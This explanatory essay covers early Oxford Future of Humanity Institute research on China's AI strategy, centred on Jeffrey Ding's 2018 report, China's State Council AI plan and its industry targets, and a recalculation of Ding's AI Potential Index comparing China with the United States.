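# Early Oxford research on China's AI strategy and capabilities

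## Why Oxford researchers began to study China's AI in 2017

In the late 2010s, a small group at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) set out to learn what China was doing in artificial intelligence and how its capabilities compared with those of the United States. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded FHI in 2005 to study the largest risks to humanity's future. The group's main publication on China was Jeffrey Ding's 2018 report *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, which estimated China's AI capability at about half of America's. Ding also translated Chinese writing on AI for a weekly newsletter and testified to a US congressional commission in 2019.

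### AlphaGo and the State Council plan

Go is a board game that people in China have played for thousands of years. It has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, and for decades programs played it badly. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean master Lee Sedol four games to one. Lee had won 18 world titles, and more than 280 million people watched the match, most of them Chinese, according to Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*.

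Ding collected several signs that the result had a strong effect in China. Searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, reached their 2016 high right after the match. In April 2016, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission attended a workshop on what the match meant for military command. AlphaGo then beat Ke Jie, the Chinese world champion, in May 2017. Ding dates this second match a year too early, but the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the correct date (CNAS 2017). The Chinese government banned news outlets from covering the second match, and Ding suggests it may have done so to protect national pride.

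Two professors who advised on China's national AI plan called AlphaGo a "Sputnik moment", after the first satellite, whose launch by the Soviet Union in October 1957 shocked the United States into spending much more on science and space. On 20 July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan (the State Council plan), which set targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, the last of which was world leadership (DigiChina, *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI*, 2017).

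AlphaGo probably sped up a decision that the Chinese government was already moving towards. The timing suggests that the game influenced the plan, and the two professors were in a position to know. But Ding also found AI in government programmes that predated AlphaGo or had little to do with it. The "Internet Plus" initiative, which was closely tied to AI, dates from 2015, and the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council released its plan. Chinese interest also followed American policy, with Baidu searches for AI jumping again in October 2016, when the Obama administration published the first of three reports on the subject.

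### The American alarm of 2017

Americans reacted quickly to the plan. Four days after it appeared, Clark (2017), writing in the AI research newsletter *Import AI*, contrasted China's rising investment with the US government's repeated cuts to science funding. The most widely circulated statements came from Eric Schmidt, at a CNAS conference in Washington on 1 November. Schmidt was then executive chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and chairman of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board.

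Schmidt summarized China's plan that day and later gave a milder forecast of his own. According to CNAS's transcript, *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), he said of the Chinese, "By 2020 they will have caught up", and added that they would be ahead of the United States by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. He then said that this was what the Chinese government had stated. His summary was stronger than the plan itself, which aimed for a world-leading level in only some fields of AI by 2025. An audience member later asked how likely the United States was to remain dominant in five years. Schmidt expected the American lead to continue over that period, and said that "in five years we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly". That suggests rough parity around November 2022, and Schmidt found it hard to see how China could have passed the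 United States by then.

The press did not always distinguish China's plan from Schmidt's own prediction. Military Times' *China on path to eclipse US with AI, warns Google head* (2017) reported that Schmidt was describing the plan, and gave his prediction of parity separately. Defense One's headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), presented the Chinese government's target as Schmidt's forecast. According to Breaking Defense's *Our Artificial Intelligence ‘Sputnik Moment’ Is Now* (2017), Schmidt expected China to catch up in about five years and then pass the United States "extremely quickly", but in the transcript he used that phrase to describe China catching up.

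Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was in the room and told Breaking Defense that Schmidt was "absolutely right" to want a national strategy. Work suggested free education for promising AI students, who in return would join a reserve corps and lend their skills to the country while working for private companies. Asked whether Americans would accept such an effort without a shock to frighten them into it, he replied, "If we wait for the Sputnik moment, we will be too far behind." Four weeks later, Cohen (2017) reported in *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* that Work thought the country was facing another "Sputnik moment".

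Chinese advisers had used the phrase about AlphaGo, and Americans were now using it about the Chinese plan that followed. Schmidt and Work offered few measurements of where either country stood. As evidence of Chinese strength, Schmidt cited the plan itself, the many leading Chinese computer scientists who came to watch AlphaGo play Ke Jie, and the success of Chinese entrants in programming contests. Some commentators were less impressed. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's artificial intelligence strategy poses credible threat to US tech leadership*, despite its title, judged that China remained behind the United States and its allies overall.

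### Why an institute concerned with advanced AI wanted facts about China

FHI's researchers had already worried about AI for years, mainly because of what might happen if machines surpassed human abilities. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the institute known for this concern. A group led by the political scientist Allan Dafoe studied the political questions of who would build such systems, under what pressures, and with what rules. Dafoe described the group as almost a dozen people in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*. The group's annual report, GovAI (2018), lists five full-time researchers and a network of affiliates, with money from the Open Philanthropy Project, the Leverhulme Trust and the Future of Life Institute. By then the group was called the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). It was still part of FHI when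 it published its report for 2020, GovAI (2020), but later became an independent organisation, and FHI closed in 2024.

China mattered to this group because of an argument about technology races. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda for the new field, defines such a race by the large gains from being ahead of a rival, whatever the absolute level of capability. Each developer in a race therefore has a reason to give up other things, including careful testing, for speed. Both may end up less cautious than either would have chosen alone, and if the technology is dangerous enough, people everywhere bear the risk. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, warned in January 2017 of a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety, and Dafoe put the warning on a slide in an undated talk, *Governing the AI Revolution*.

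On this argument, the size of the leader's lead matters for safety as well as national rank. Dafoe thought it plausible that a race is more dangerous when the lead is smaller, because a leader who is far ahead can slow down without being overtaken. But he left open whether that conclusion is robust, and cited an economic model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. Applying either view to the United States and China required knowing the size of the lead, and Dafoe called China a "relatively poorly understood and potentially pivotal actor".

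In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Dafoe also pointed out that perception alone, even if false, can start an arms race. If one government thinks that another regards AI as decisive, it has to plan for how the other will behave, even if it doubts the premise. The example was Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Newspapers everywhere repeated it and security experts took it seriously, though Putin had made it off the cuff while giving students feedback on their science projects.

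A 2013 FHI model by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which Dafoe's agenda cites, raises an objection to this fact-finding. In the model, competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed, and the danger rises the more they know about one another's capabilities. A team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. Good information about China would then calm people only if it showed that China was further behind than they feared. In 2018 Ding thought it did, but no one could have known that in advance.

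Ding gave two reasons for the work in an August 2019 interview for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019). China was probably second only to the United States in overall AI capability, so anyone thinking about advanced AI had to reckon with it. And even if the press had exaggerated Chinese strength, powerful people would still use China as a bogeyman, or as a Sputnik, to justify policies they already wanted. Ding's example was a leaked memo from the US National Security Council, which cited China's lead in AI as a reason to centralise America's 5G telephone network and barely connected the two. (Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* tells how technology companies later made similar use of China.)

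### The people

Ding did most of the research. A Rhodes scholar working towards a doctorate in international relations at Oxford, Ding spoke fluent Mandarin, had worked at the US State Department and Hong Kong's Legislative Council, and became GovAI's China lead. Ding wrote *Deciphering China's AI Dream* alone, but thanks more than a dozen people for comments. They include Brian Tse, who later founded the Beijing organisation Concordia AI; Helen Toner, later a member of OpenAI's board; and Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military whose findings Ding uses in the report. Ding rewrote large parts of the report in response to feedback from another reader, Danit Gal.

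Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, also on that list, was a visiting researcher at FHI. She discussed China's prospects on the podcast episode *Is China leading the way in AI?*, travelled to China on a German-Chinese programme for young professionals, and wrote with GovAI's Jade Leung about the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In 2018, Remco Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding argued in *Foreign Affairs* against treating AI as a zero-sum contest between the United States and China.

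### Three meanings of "the gap"

Schmidt, Dafoe and Ding all talked about how far China was behind, but the phrase can mean at least three things.

An input gap is a difference between two countries' shares of the chips, researchers, data and money that go into AI. Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* reports a count of about 18,200 AI scientists and engineers in China at the end of 2017, which is 63% of the roughly 29,000 in the United States. The size of this gap depends on which researchers one counts, since China ranked only sixth in the number of highly cited researchers.

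A performance gap is the difference between how well two countries' best AI models do on the same tests. If the best American model scores 80 on a mathematics exam and the best Chinese model scores 70, the gap is ten points. If the best American model scored 70 seven months earlier, the gap is also seven months. Schmidt's "same level" in five years is most naturally read as a forecast about the performance gap, though he named no test.

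An adoption gap is a difference in how widely firms, people and public bodies use AI. Two countries could have equally good models for reading X-rays, but half the hospitals in one might use them and only a tenth in the other. Ding came to think that adoption mattered most in the competition, and told the Future of Life Institute that the competition was over who could best absorb advances from abroad and spread them through the economy.

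People easily confuse these meanings. In the same interview, the host, Lucas Perry, called China's aim of matching the leading countries by 2020 perhaps a bit ambitious, given Ding's estimate that China had half of America's capability. But Ding had based that estimate largely on inputs, and having half the inputs does not correspond to being any particular number of months behind.

Suppose China always has half as much computing power, or compute, as the United States, and both totals double every *T* months. China then has the compute today that the United States had *T* months ago, so its lag in compute is *T* months. (For any other constant share *s* of the US total, the lag is *T* × log₂(1/*s*).) Dafoe quotes very different values for *T* in his research agenda. The compute used to train the leading AI systems had been doubling every 3.5 months, while the compute that a dollar buys had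 recently been doubling only every three to five years. Half the compute could therefore mean a lag of 3.5 months if both countries keep pace with the leading systems, or of several years if both hold their budgets flat and wait for cheaper chips. If neither total grew, China's share would stay at one half, but its lag would lengthen by a month every month.

That lag is only in compute, and performance need not rise in proportion to it. If a model's score grew with the tenth root of its compute, to take an illustrative figure, half the compute would still give 93% of the score. A follower can also read the leader's published research and skip the failed experiments. Individual companies train models, so one Chinese company with a large part of the national compute might match an American rival that shares a bigger total with five others. In 2018, Dafoe listed most of this as unknown: how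 performance scales with compute and data, how breakthroughs depend on inputs, and how easily a latecomer could leapfrog the leader.

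## What the Chinese policy documents showed

In its July 2017 plan, the State Council claimed that China ranked second in the world for papers and patents and led in voice and image recognition. It also conceded that China trailed developed countries, lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. This account comes from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists on Chinese technology policy.

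In *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (March 2018), Ding read the State Council's 2017 plan as one of a long series and compared it with older Chinese science plans, the plans of individual ministries and the AI strategies of other countries. Anything that also appeared in the older plans could not have been new in 2017, and ministries that claimed the same job may be in conflict. Ding used these comparisons to argue against the beliefs that the State Council plan began China's AI planning and that Chinese AI policy is top-down and monolithic.

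### Three stages and their targets

The State Council set a goal for each of three dates and attached a size for the AI industry to each.

| By | Goal for China's AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | RMB 150 billion ($22.5 billion) | RMB 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some fields | RMB 400 billion ($60.3 billion) | RMB 5 trillion |
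| 2030 | The world's primary centre of AI innovation | RMB 1 trillion ($150.8 billion) | RMB 10 trillion |

DigiChina's translators called these amounts the "scale" of the industry. Ding preferred "gross output", which is the value of everything an industry sells, both to final buyers and to other firms as inputs. Suppose a chip designer sells RMB 1 million of chips to a camera maker, which sells the finished cameras for RMB 3 million. Gross output is RMB 4 million, although the final buyers paid only RMB 3 million, because the total includes the chips twice. The targets are therefore larger than the industry's contribution to GDP would be.

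The line between "core" and "related" is vague, so Ding borrowed a definition from a 2016 government plan. Under that plan, core AI meant basic research in fields such as deep learning, basic software and hardware such as chips and sensors, and applied research in areas such as computer vision. The definition excluded smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots.

Ding described the 2020 target as a tenfold increase in three years. The starting point came from iiMedia, a Chinese market-research firm, which put the industry's output at RMB 10 billion in 2016 and about 15 billion in 2017. The day after the plan's release, Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) had made the same calculation from the same firm's estimate and noted that the State Council gave no starting figure. Ding acknowledged that the planners might have had a different figure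 in mind.

The planners may well have started from a figure higher than RMB 15 billion. *Output of China's AI industry to reach 160b yuan by 2020* (2018), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, cites an industry conference document that put 2017 output at more than RMB 70 billion. The 2020 target is only about double that. Starting from 15 billion, the core industry would have to more than double every year until 2020, then slow abruptly to about 22% growth a year until 2025 and 20% until 2030. Starting from 70 billion, the three rates are 29%, 22% and 20%, which looks much more like a path a planner would set.

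Ding's report contains another reason to think iiMedia's count was narrow. In October 2017, Alibaba announced $15 billion of research spending, with AI as a priority. That is about RMB 100 billion, more than six times iiMedia's figure for the whole industry's output that year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, even if Alibaba meant to spread the money over several years and spend much of it on other things.

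### Planning before 2017

The State Council mentioned in the plan that the government had already issued a three-year AI programme. Ding traced the approach back further, to a science plan of February 2006 that ran until 2020. That plan called for "indigenous innovation" and came with an estimated RMB 500 billion and sixteen "megaprojects", large state programmes in chosen technologies such as integrated circuits and nuclear reactors.

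The robotics plan of April 2016 set a goal of making 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. Four agencies then issued the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre), which aimed at an AI market worth hundreds of billions of RMB. In November, the State Council issued its *National 13th Five-Year Plan for the Development of Strategic Emerging Industries* (2016). Ding found that it listed AI sixth among 69 major tasks, just below tasks such as rural broadband and better radio and television networks. In February 2017, officials added "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" to a new list of megaprojects.

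This is strong evidence that planning came first, since the documents are dated and the State Council referred to one of them. The 2017 plan made AI a higher priority by giving it its own national strategy, when previously it had been one item on long lists.

Ding also compared AI with biotechnology, which the Chinese government had promoted in much the same way since the 1980s. The government began with a modest programme, then created a national centre and thirty key laboratories. It put about RMB 1.5 billion into the field between 1986 and 2000. Chinese scientists made advances in cloning, but only 2.5% of the new molecules discovered worldwide between 2007 and 2015 came from China, compared with 56.3% from the United States. Ding expected AI to differ mainly because of the companies involved. The genomics firm BGI raised $81 million when it went public, about one three-hundredth of what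 Alibaba had raised.

To compare China's strategy with those of other countries, Ding drew on a November 2017 book on foreign strategies by researchers from the technology company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an institute under the industry ministry. They described America as defending its lead and Japan as a robot superpower, and gave the chapter on China a title about moving from "running after" to "setting the pace". Some analysts thought the Obama administration's AI reports had influenced the State Council plan. Ding thought this reasonable but warned in a footnote against "mirror-imaging", or assuming that a rival interprets events as one would oneself.

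### Who was in charge

Chinese science policy has a history of open disputes. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft the 2006 plan, and as it shifted towards megaprojects, scientists objected to bureaucrats' growing control over research. In 2004 a group of prominent Chinese scientists attacked the draft in a special issue of *Nature*.

Ding saw signs of something similar in AI. The 2016 programme had given responsibility for the AI industry to four bodies: the science ministry, the industry ministry, the internet regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission, which is the central planning agency. In 2017 the State Council put the office for carrying out its plan inside the science ministry, and Ding found no mention of the other three. A researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations took this as the science ministry staking its claim. But when the office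 opened four months later, fifteen offices had a share in the work, and the announcement named the planning agency alongside the science ministry. In December the industry ministry issued its own plan for 2018–2020, with benchmarks for particular products, after convening thirty leading companies to help develop them. (DigiChina's *Translation* gives the full text.)

This evidence of rivalry is circumstantial. The State Council's 2016 plan for emerging industries had an appendix that assigned tasks to particular ministries, so a follow-up plan from one ministry is ordinary procedure, and the industry ministry presented its plan as a way to carry out the State Council's. Authority was spread across fifteen offices, but that does not show that they disagreed.

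The case against a monolith is stronger at lower levels of government. In the provincial AI plan, *江苏省新一代人工智能产业发展实施意见* (2018), the Jiangsu Economic and Information Technology Commission begins by saying that it wrote the plan to carry out the two national ones. At a still lower level, the Xuhui District Government in Shanghai wrote its own AI plan, in which it boasted of having taken up AI before the rest of the city and put the output of its AI and related industries at RMB 45.3 billion in 2020. The central government set the broad direction, as the common view holds, and local officials then competed to respond. These local documents fit Ding's description of many actors pursuing their own interests while responding to broad signals from the centre.

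The State Council also listed "market-dominant" among the plan's basic principles and gave companies the main role in choosing technical approaches. In November 2017 the science ministry named four private companies to lead national AI platforms, and the press called them the "national team". The ministry assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and voice technology to iFlytek. Ding thought the endorsement might help these companies, for example by giving Tencent wider access to hospital data, but might also weaken competition in their fields.

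### The policy tools

Ding sorted the government's tools by what he called the four drivers of AI progress: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector.

Under a June 2014 policy, the Chinese government backed "national champions" in the chip industry, such as Tsinghua Unigroup, and a national fund had raised more than $20 billion toward a goal of $138 billion. In October 2017 the science ministry announced a project to build chips for neural networks by 2021 with 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40. The government also encouraged companies to buy foreign chip technology, but this was getting harder. In September 2017 the White House stopped a state-backed Chinese fund from buying an American semiconductor company, only the fourth time a president had blocked a corporate acquisition on national security grounds.

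China's 2017 cybersecurity law kept foreign firms from storing data on Chinese customers abroad, which favoured domestic companies at home but discouraged the pooling of data across borders. Some of the largest technology companies had agreed in 2016 to share data with the authorities, and regulators discussed taking 1% stakes in such companies, with board seats. But in January 2018 the government issued a standard for personal information that the American analyst Samm Sacks judged more onerous than the European Union's data protection rules. Ding saw this as a reason to doubt that lax privacy protection would keep helping Chinese AI.

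The State Council wanted to "gather" research talent from abroad and "train" it at home through new AI degrees and institutes. Its main way of recruiting from abroad was the Thousand Talents programme, which offered grants of RMB 3 million to people who moved to China full-time. The programme selected 1,510 scientists from 6,200 applicants between 2009 and 2011. Ding reported that such programmes had still failed to bring back the best Chinese scientists, who disliked the pressure for quick results, lacked the local connections needed to advance and worried about their children's schooling. But the one study Ding cites for this failure dates from 2008, before those scientists were selected, so it can only describe earlier schemes.

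Government guidance funds supported the commercial sector. Local governments and state-owned companies set up these investment pools to steer money into favoured industries. Their announced fundraising target for 2016 was RMB 3.3 trillion ($500 billion), 50% more than private funds raised. Similar schemes had helped to build Israel's technology industry, but none of China's 911 funds had yet made a successful exit, meaning a profitable sale of its stake in a company. Ding blamed limits on where and in what the funds could invest, and complicated rules for selling. The funds may also have been too new, because a stake in a start-up usually takes years to sell.

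Policy documents are poor evidence of spending, as the guidance funds show. The funds had a target of $500 billion, but Ding could report only that the government had invested "more than USD 1 billion" in domestic start-ups. The two amounts may cover different periods and purposes, but anyone who took the target for money spent would have been badly wrong. The State Council named no sums in the resources section of its plan, and asked officials to use existing funds and attract private capital. Such texts show what officials want, how they rank their goals and which office claims each one. Ding had to use other sources to find out whether the talent programmes and the funds worked.

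### What became of the targets

The targets for industry size look easier to check, since officials later reported figures for the core AI industry. In September 2020 a vice minister of industry said it was worth RMB 51 billion at the end of 2019, a third of the target for 2020, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). iiMedia Research's industry report, *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告*, gave the same number. This figure fits Ding's starting point of 15 billion much better than the rival 70 billion. Xinhua's *China's AI market to reach 71b yuan in 2020* (2019) reported that the Internet Society of China had forecast only 71 billion for 2020. On these narrow counts, China was going to miss the target by a wide margin.

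Four months later, China seemed to have doubled its target. CAICT, an institute under the industry ministry, valued the AI industry at RMB 303.1 billion in 2020, up 15.1% from 2019, according to Xinhua. That growth rate implies about RMB 263 billion for 2019, five times what the vice minister had announced. CAICT's figure was for the "AI industry", without the word "core".

Then in June 2022 the industry minister said the core AI industry had passed RMB 400 billion, the target for 2025 (Global Times, *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan*, 2022). If the ministry had kept to one definition, the core industry would have grown eightfold in two and a half years. More probably, officials switched to a wider count, something like CAICT's, but still called it "core". The official figures are therefore not enough to determine whether China met the 2020 target.

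| Year | RMB billion | Label | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 15 | AI industry | iiMedia |
| 2017 | over 70 | AI industry | Conference document |
| 2018 | 33.9 | AI market | Internet Society of China |
| 2019 | 51 | Core AI industry | Industry ministry |
| 2020 | 303.1 | AI industry | CAICT |
| 2022 (June) | over 400 | Core AI industry | Industry ministry |
| 2025 | over 1,200 | Core AI industry | Industry ministry |

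The result for 2025 is clearer. A later industry minister put the core industry above RMB 1.2 trillion that year, three times the 2025 target and already more than the 2030 target, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) reported that CAICT reached the same total for the "AI industry", with 55% from applications, 38% from foundations and 7% from models and frameworks. Many of those applications would have counted as "related" under the definition Ding used. Excluding all of them still leaves about RMB 540 billion, so China probably met the 2025 target even on a strict reading, unless the foundations include a lot of ordinary computing equipment.

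Any finer comparison is risky because estimates of the industry's size differ. CAICT reported growth of 40% in 2025, which implies an industry of about RMB 860 billion in 2024. But the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025) valued the capital's core AI industries at nearly RMB 350 billion in 2024 and called this half of the national total, which implies only about RMB 700 billion. In August 2026, Xinhua was still describing the standards for defining the AI sector and AI companies as something CAICT had drafted to give the statistics a common basis. The totals also measure sales, and high sales don't necessarily mean that a country has the best models.

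### Central direction since 2018

Recent research mostly supports Ding's picture of a strong signal from the central government and considerable freedom below it, except in chips. *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, describes heavy financial support for big semiconductor companies alongside policies that keep the software field open and active. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that were wholly "independent and controllable". Since 2023 the government has also required public chatbots and the models behind them to pass a review before launch, which gives it much more control over what companies release than the 1% stakes under discussion when Ding wrote.

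The science ministry's choice of companies has only partly held up. All four members of the 2017 "national team" are still among the key firms that Kong and Li (2026) list in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"*, written for the East Asian Institute in Singapore. But MERICS names ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the leaders of China's consumer AI market, and only Alibaba was on the team. The government also still favours guidance funds, whatever their early record. MERICS reports a state-backed AI fund of RMB 60 billion in January 2025, and preparations two months later for a guidance fund of RMB 1 trillion to invest in advanced technology companies.

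Kong and Li warn that heavy local investment in data centres, computing hubs and pilot projects risks overcapacity. They say some facilities already stand partly idle, citing a March 2025 article in *MIT Technology Review*, but they don't say how much of the capacity is used, so the size of the waste is unclear. The central government is now trying to pool computing power across provinces through a national network, partly to put more of it to use. Kong and Li's table of twelve leading AI cities and clusters also suggests duplication, because four of the twelve specialise in self-driving vehicles and four in chips. Some of that overlap may be useful competition, and Kong and Li stress how specialised the regions have become.

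The industry has nevertheless remained concentrated in a few regions. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong held more than 80% of it in 2025, according to CAICT. Jiangsu was not among them, though its officials had described the province in 2018 as an important national base for AI.

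## The AI Potential Index

China's plans and targets gave Ding little idea of how strong the country already was in AI, so Ding estimated this by combining figures on each of the four drivers into one score from 0 to 100, the AI Potential Index (AIPI). The score approximates a country's share of the world's AI capability, so a country with complete control of the technology would score 100. China scored 17 and the United States 33. Ding based the statement that China had about half of America's AI capability entirely on those two scores.

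Ding used eight countable proxies for AI capability, which can't be measured directly, and expressed each as a percentage of the world total.

### How Ding calculated the score

| Driver | Proxy measure | Year | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of the semiconductor market | 2015 | 4% | 50% |
| Hardware | Financing of FPGA chip-makers | 2017 | 7.6% ($34.4 million) | 42.4% ($192.5 million) |
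| Data | Mobile phone users | 2016 | 20.0% (1.4 billion) | 5.5% (416.7 million) |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | Undated (2017 source) | 13.1% (39,200) | 26.2% (78,700) |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at the AAAI conference | 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial AI sector | Number of AI companies | 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial AI sector | Investment in AI companies | 2012–2016 | 6.6% ($2.6 billion) | 43.4% ($17.2 billion) |
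| Commercial AI sector | Equity funding of AI start-ups | 2017 | 48% | 38% |

An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture, which helps when AI software changes quickly. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) runs one of the leading research conferences. Equity funding is money that investors pay for part-ownership of a company.

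Ding first averaged the proxies within each driver. For hardware, China's 4 and 7.6 average 5.8, and America's 50 and 42.4 average 46.2. Ding then averaged the four drivers:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17.1

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 32.5

China's unrounded score is 0.53 times that of the United States. The United States leads by eight to one in hardware, by a little over two to one in research, and by 1.6 to one in the commercial sector. China leads only in data, by 3.6 to one.

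Ding gave the four drivers equal weight, so a proxy counts for more when its driver has fewer proxies. The number of mobile users is the only proxy for data and makes up a quarter of the score. Each hardware and research proxy makes up an eighth, and each commercial proxy, such as AI start-up funding, makes up a twelfth. A plain average of all eight proxies would give China 17.9 and the United States 37.0, a ratio of 0.48.

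The published scores for the United States and China add up to about 50 out of 100, which would mean that the rest of the world had as much AI capability in 2018 as the two countries combined. That is hard to believe, and it results partly from the data driver, since three-quarters of the world's mobile users lived in other countries.

### What the eight figures measure

Ding wanted to compare China's and the United States' shares of the world's data. The president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had forecast that China would hold 20% by 2020, and the consultancy CCID had forecast 30% by 2030. Ding found no matching figures for the United States, so he compared the number of mobile users in each country instead.

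The mobile figures are slightly inconsistent. If China's 1.4 billion users are 20.0% of the world total, the total is 7.0 billion, but if the United States' 416.7 million are 5.5%, it is about 7.6 billion. With the larger total, China's share would be 18.5%, which would lower its score by less than half a point. The American figure exceeds the country's population of about 323 million because the World Bank series that Ding used counts subscriptions, and many people have more than one.

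A larger problem is that a company can collect data from people in other countries. Google and Facebook had users across much of the world, though China blocked them. A count of phones attributes those users to the countries where they live. Ding recognised this and wrote that a better measure would include data held by multinational companies. Other measures would favour China more. Ding cites a report by the investment firm Sinovation and the consultancy Eurasia Group, which found that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans.

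The hardware figures have little to do with AI in particular. Ding labelled the semiconductor figure as a share of production, but 50% looks like the share of sales that goes to American companies, wherever they make their chips. Castro and McLaughlin (2021) reported in *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, written for the Center for Data Innovation in Washington, that this share had been 45% to 50% for more than a decade. But America's share of the world's chip-manufacturing capacity had fallen to 12% by 2020. The FPGA figure comes from only four companies, two in each country. Ding wrote that graphics processors (GPUs) were the best chips for training AI, and that four of the top ten American chip-makers specialised in them, compared with none of the top ten Chinese ones. The index doesn't measure GPUs, though, and including them would probably have widened the hardware gap.

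The figures for FPGA financing, AI experts and AI companies, three of the eight proxies, come from a single 2017 report by Tencent's research institute and IT Juzi, a Chinese company that tracks start-ups. The report based its count of experts on who worked for AI companies. A country with more AI companies will usually have more people working for them, so the research driver partly repeats the commercial driver.

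A headcount also ignores experience. According to another source that Ding cites, nearly half of America's AI researchers had worked for more than ten years, compared with a quarter of China's. If those proportions apply to the people in the headcount, the United States had about 39,000 experienced researchers and China fewer than 10,000, a ratio of four to one instead of two to one. The conference figures are based on the country of each co-author's employer. China's share of AAAI presentations had risen from 12.1% in 2010 to 20.5% in 2015, and Ding warned that a figure without 2016 and 2017 might not reflect the current state of research.

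Counts of AI companies depend heavily on the definition. Ding's figures give the United States less than twice as many as China. *How Innovative Is China in AI?* (2024), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, gives the United States nearly five times as many. It also notes that studies define an AI company differently. A ratio of five to one in Ding's table would have lowered China's score by about one point.

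The funding figures are the least stable. For 2012–2016, Ding used estimates from China's Wuzhen Institute, in which Chinese AI companies raised 15% as much as American ones. The Tencent and IT Juzi report put the proportion at 65%, though Ding could not establish which years it covered. China's share of the world's AI start-up funding jumped from 11.3% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. China would have scored 14 if Ding had used the 2016 figure instead of the 2017 one. Castro and McLaughlin found that Chinese AI firms raised 80% as much as American ones over 2017 and 2018 but only about 40% as much in 2019.

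### Could data make up the difference?

Qi Lu, a former Microsoft executive who was then Baidu's chief operating officer, argued that China was best placed to exploit AI because data was the "primary means of production". Ding used the index to calculate how much more important data would have to be than the other drivers for China to catch up.

Let *w* be the weight of data when each of the other three drivers has a weight of 1. Those three add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the two countries are level when

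20*w* + 48.5 = 5.5*w* + 124.6

This gives 14.5*w* = 76.1, so *w* is about 5.2. For the two countries to tie, at 18.6 each, data would need more than five times the weight of each other driver, which would make it 64% of the score instead of 25%.

Ding's answer was "over four times", which is correct but low. Ding multiplied the data driver by a number *x*, divided each of the others by *x*, and found that the scores matched when *x* was 2.29. Since both factors were greater than 2, Ding concluded that the relative weight of data had to be more than 2 × 2. A more precise figure is 2.29 × 2.29, or about 5.2, which makes Lu's position a little harder to defend than Ding suggested.

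The result depends on how well phones serve as a proxy for data. If China's share of useful data were 30%, the figure CCID forecast for 2030, and America's stayed at 5.5%, data would need only about three times the weight of each other driver. If China's share stayed at 20% but American companies' foreign users raised the US share to 15%, data would need about fifteen times the weight. Ding's test was a good way to make Lu's claim precise, but it could not confirm or refute the claim without a better measure of data. It also leaves out changes in the technology. Helen Toner pointed out to Ding that future algorithms might need less ready-made data because developers can, for example, train robots in simulation.

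### How far "half" depends on the choices

The recalculations below are not Ding's. Each one makes a single change to the published figures and otherwise follows Ding's method.

| Change | China | United States | China as a fraction of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as published) | 17.1 | 32.5 | 0.53 |
| Leave out data | 16.2 | 41.5 | 0.39 |
| Leave out hardware | 20.9 | 28.0 | 0.75 |
| Leave out 2017 start-up funding | 14.4 | 32.9 | 0.44 |
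| Leave out 2012–2016 investment | 19.5 | 32.3 | 0.61 |
| Replace 2012–2016 investment with the Tencent and IT Juzi estimate | 19.3 | 33.2 | 0.58 |
| Add supercomputers to hardware | 19.3 | 31.5 | 0.61 |
| Add company acquisitions to the commercial sector | 15.7 | 35.2 | 0.45 |

The United States leads in every row. Only the data driver favours China, so no reweighting of the other three could put China ahead. China's score ranges from about two-fifths to three-quarters of the US score, and it changes most when hardware or data is excluded, because the two countries differ most on those drivers.

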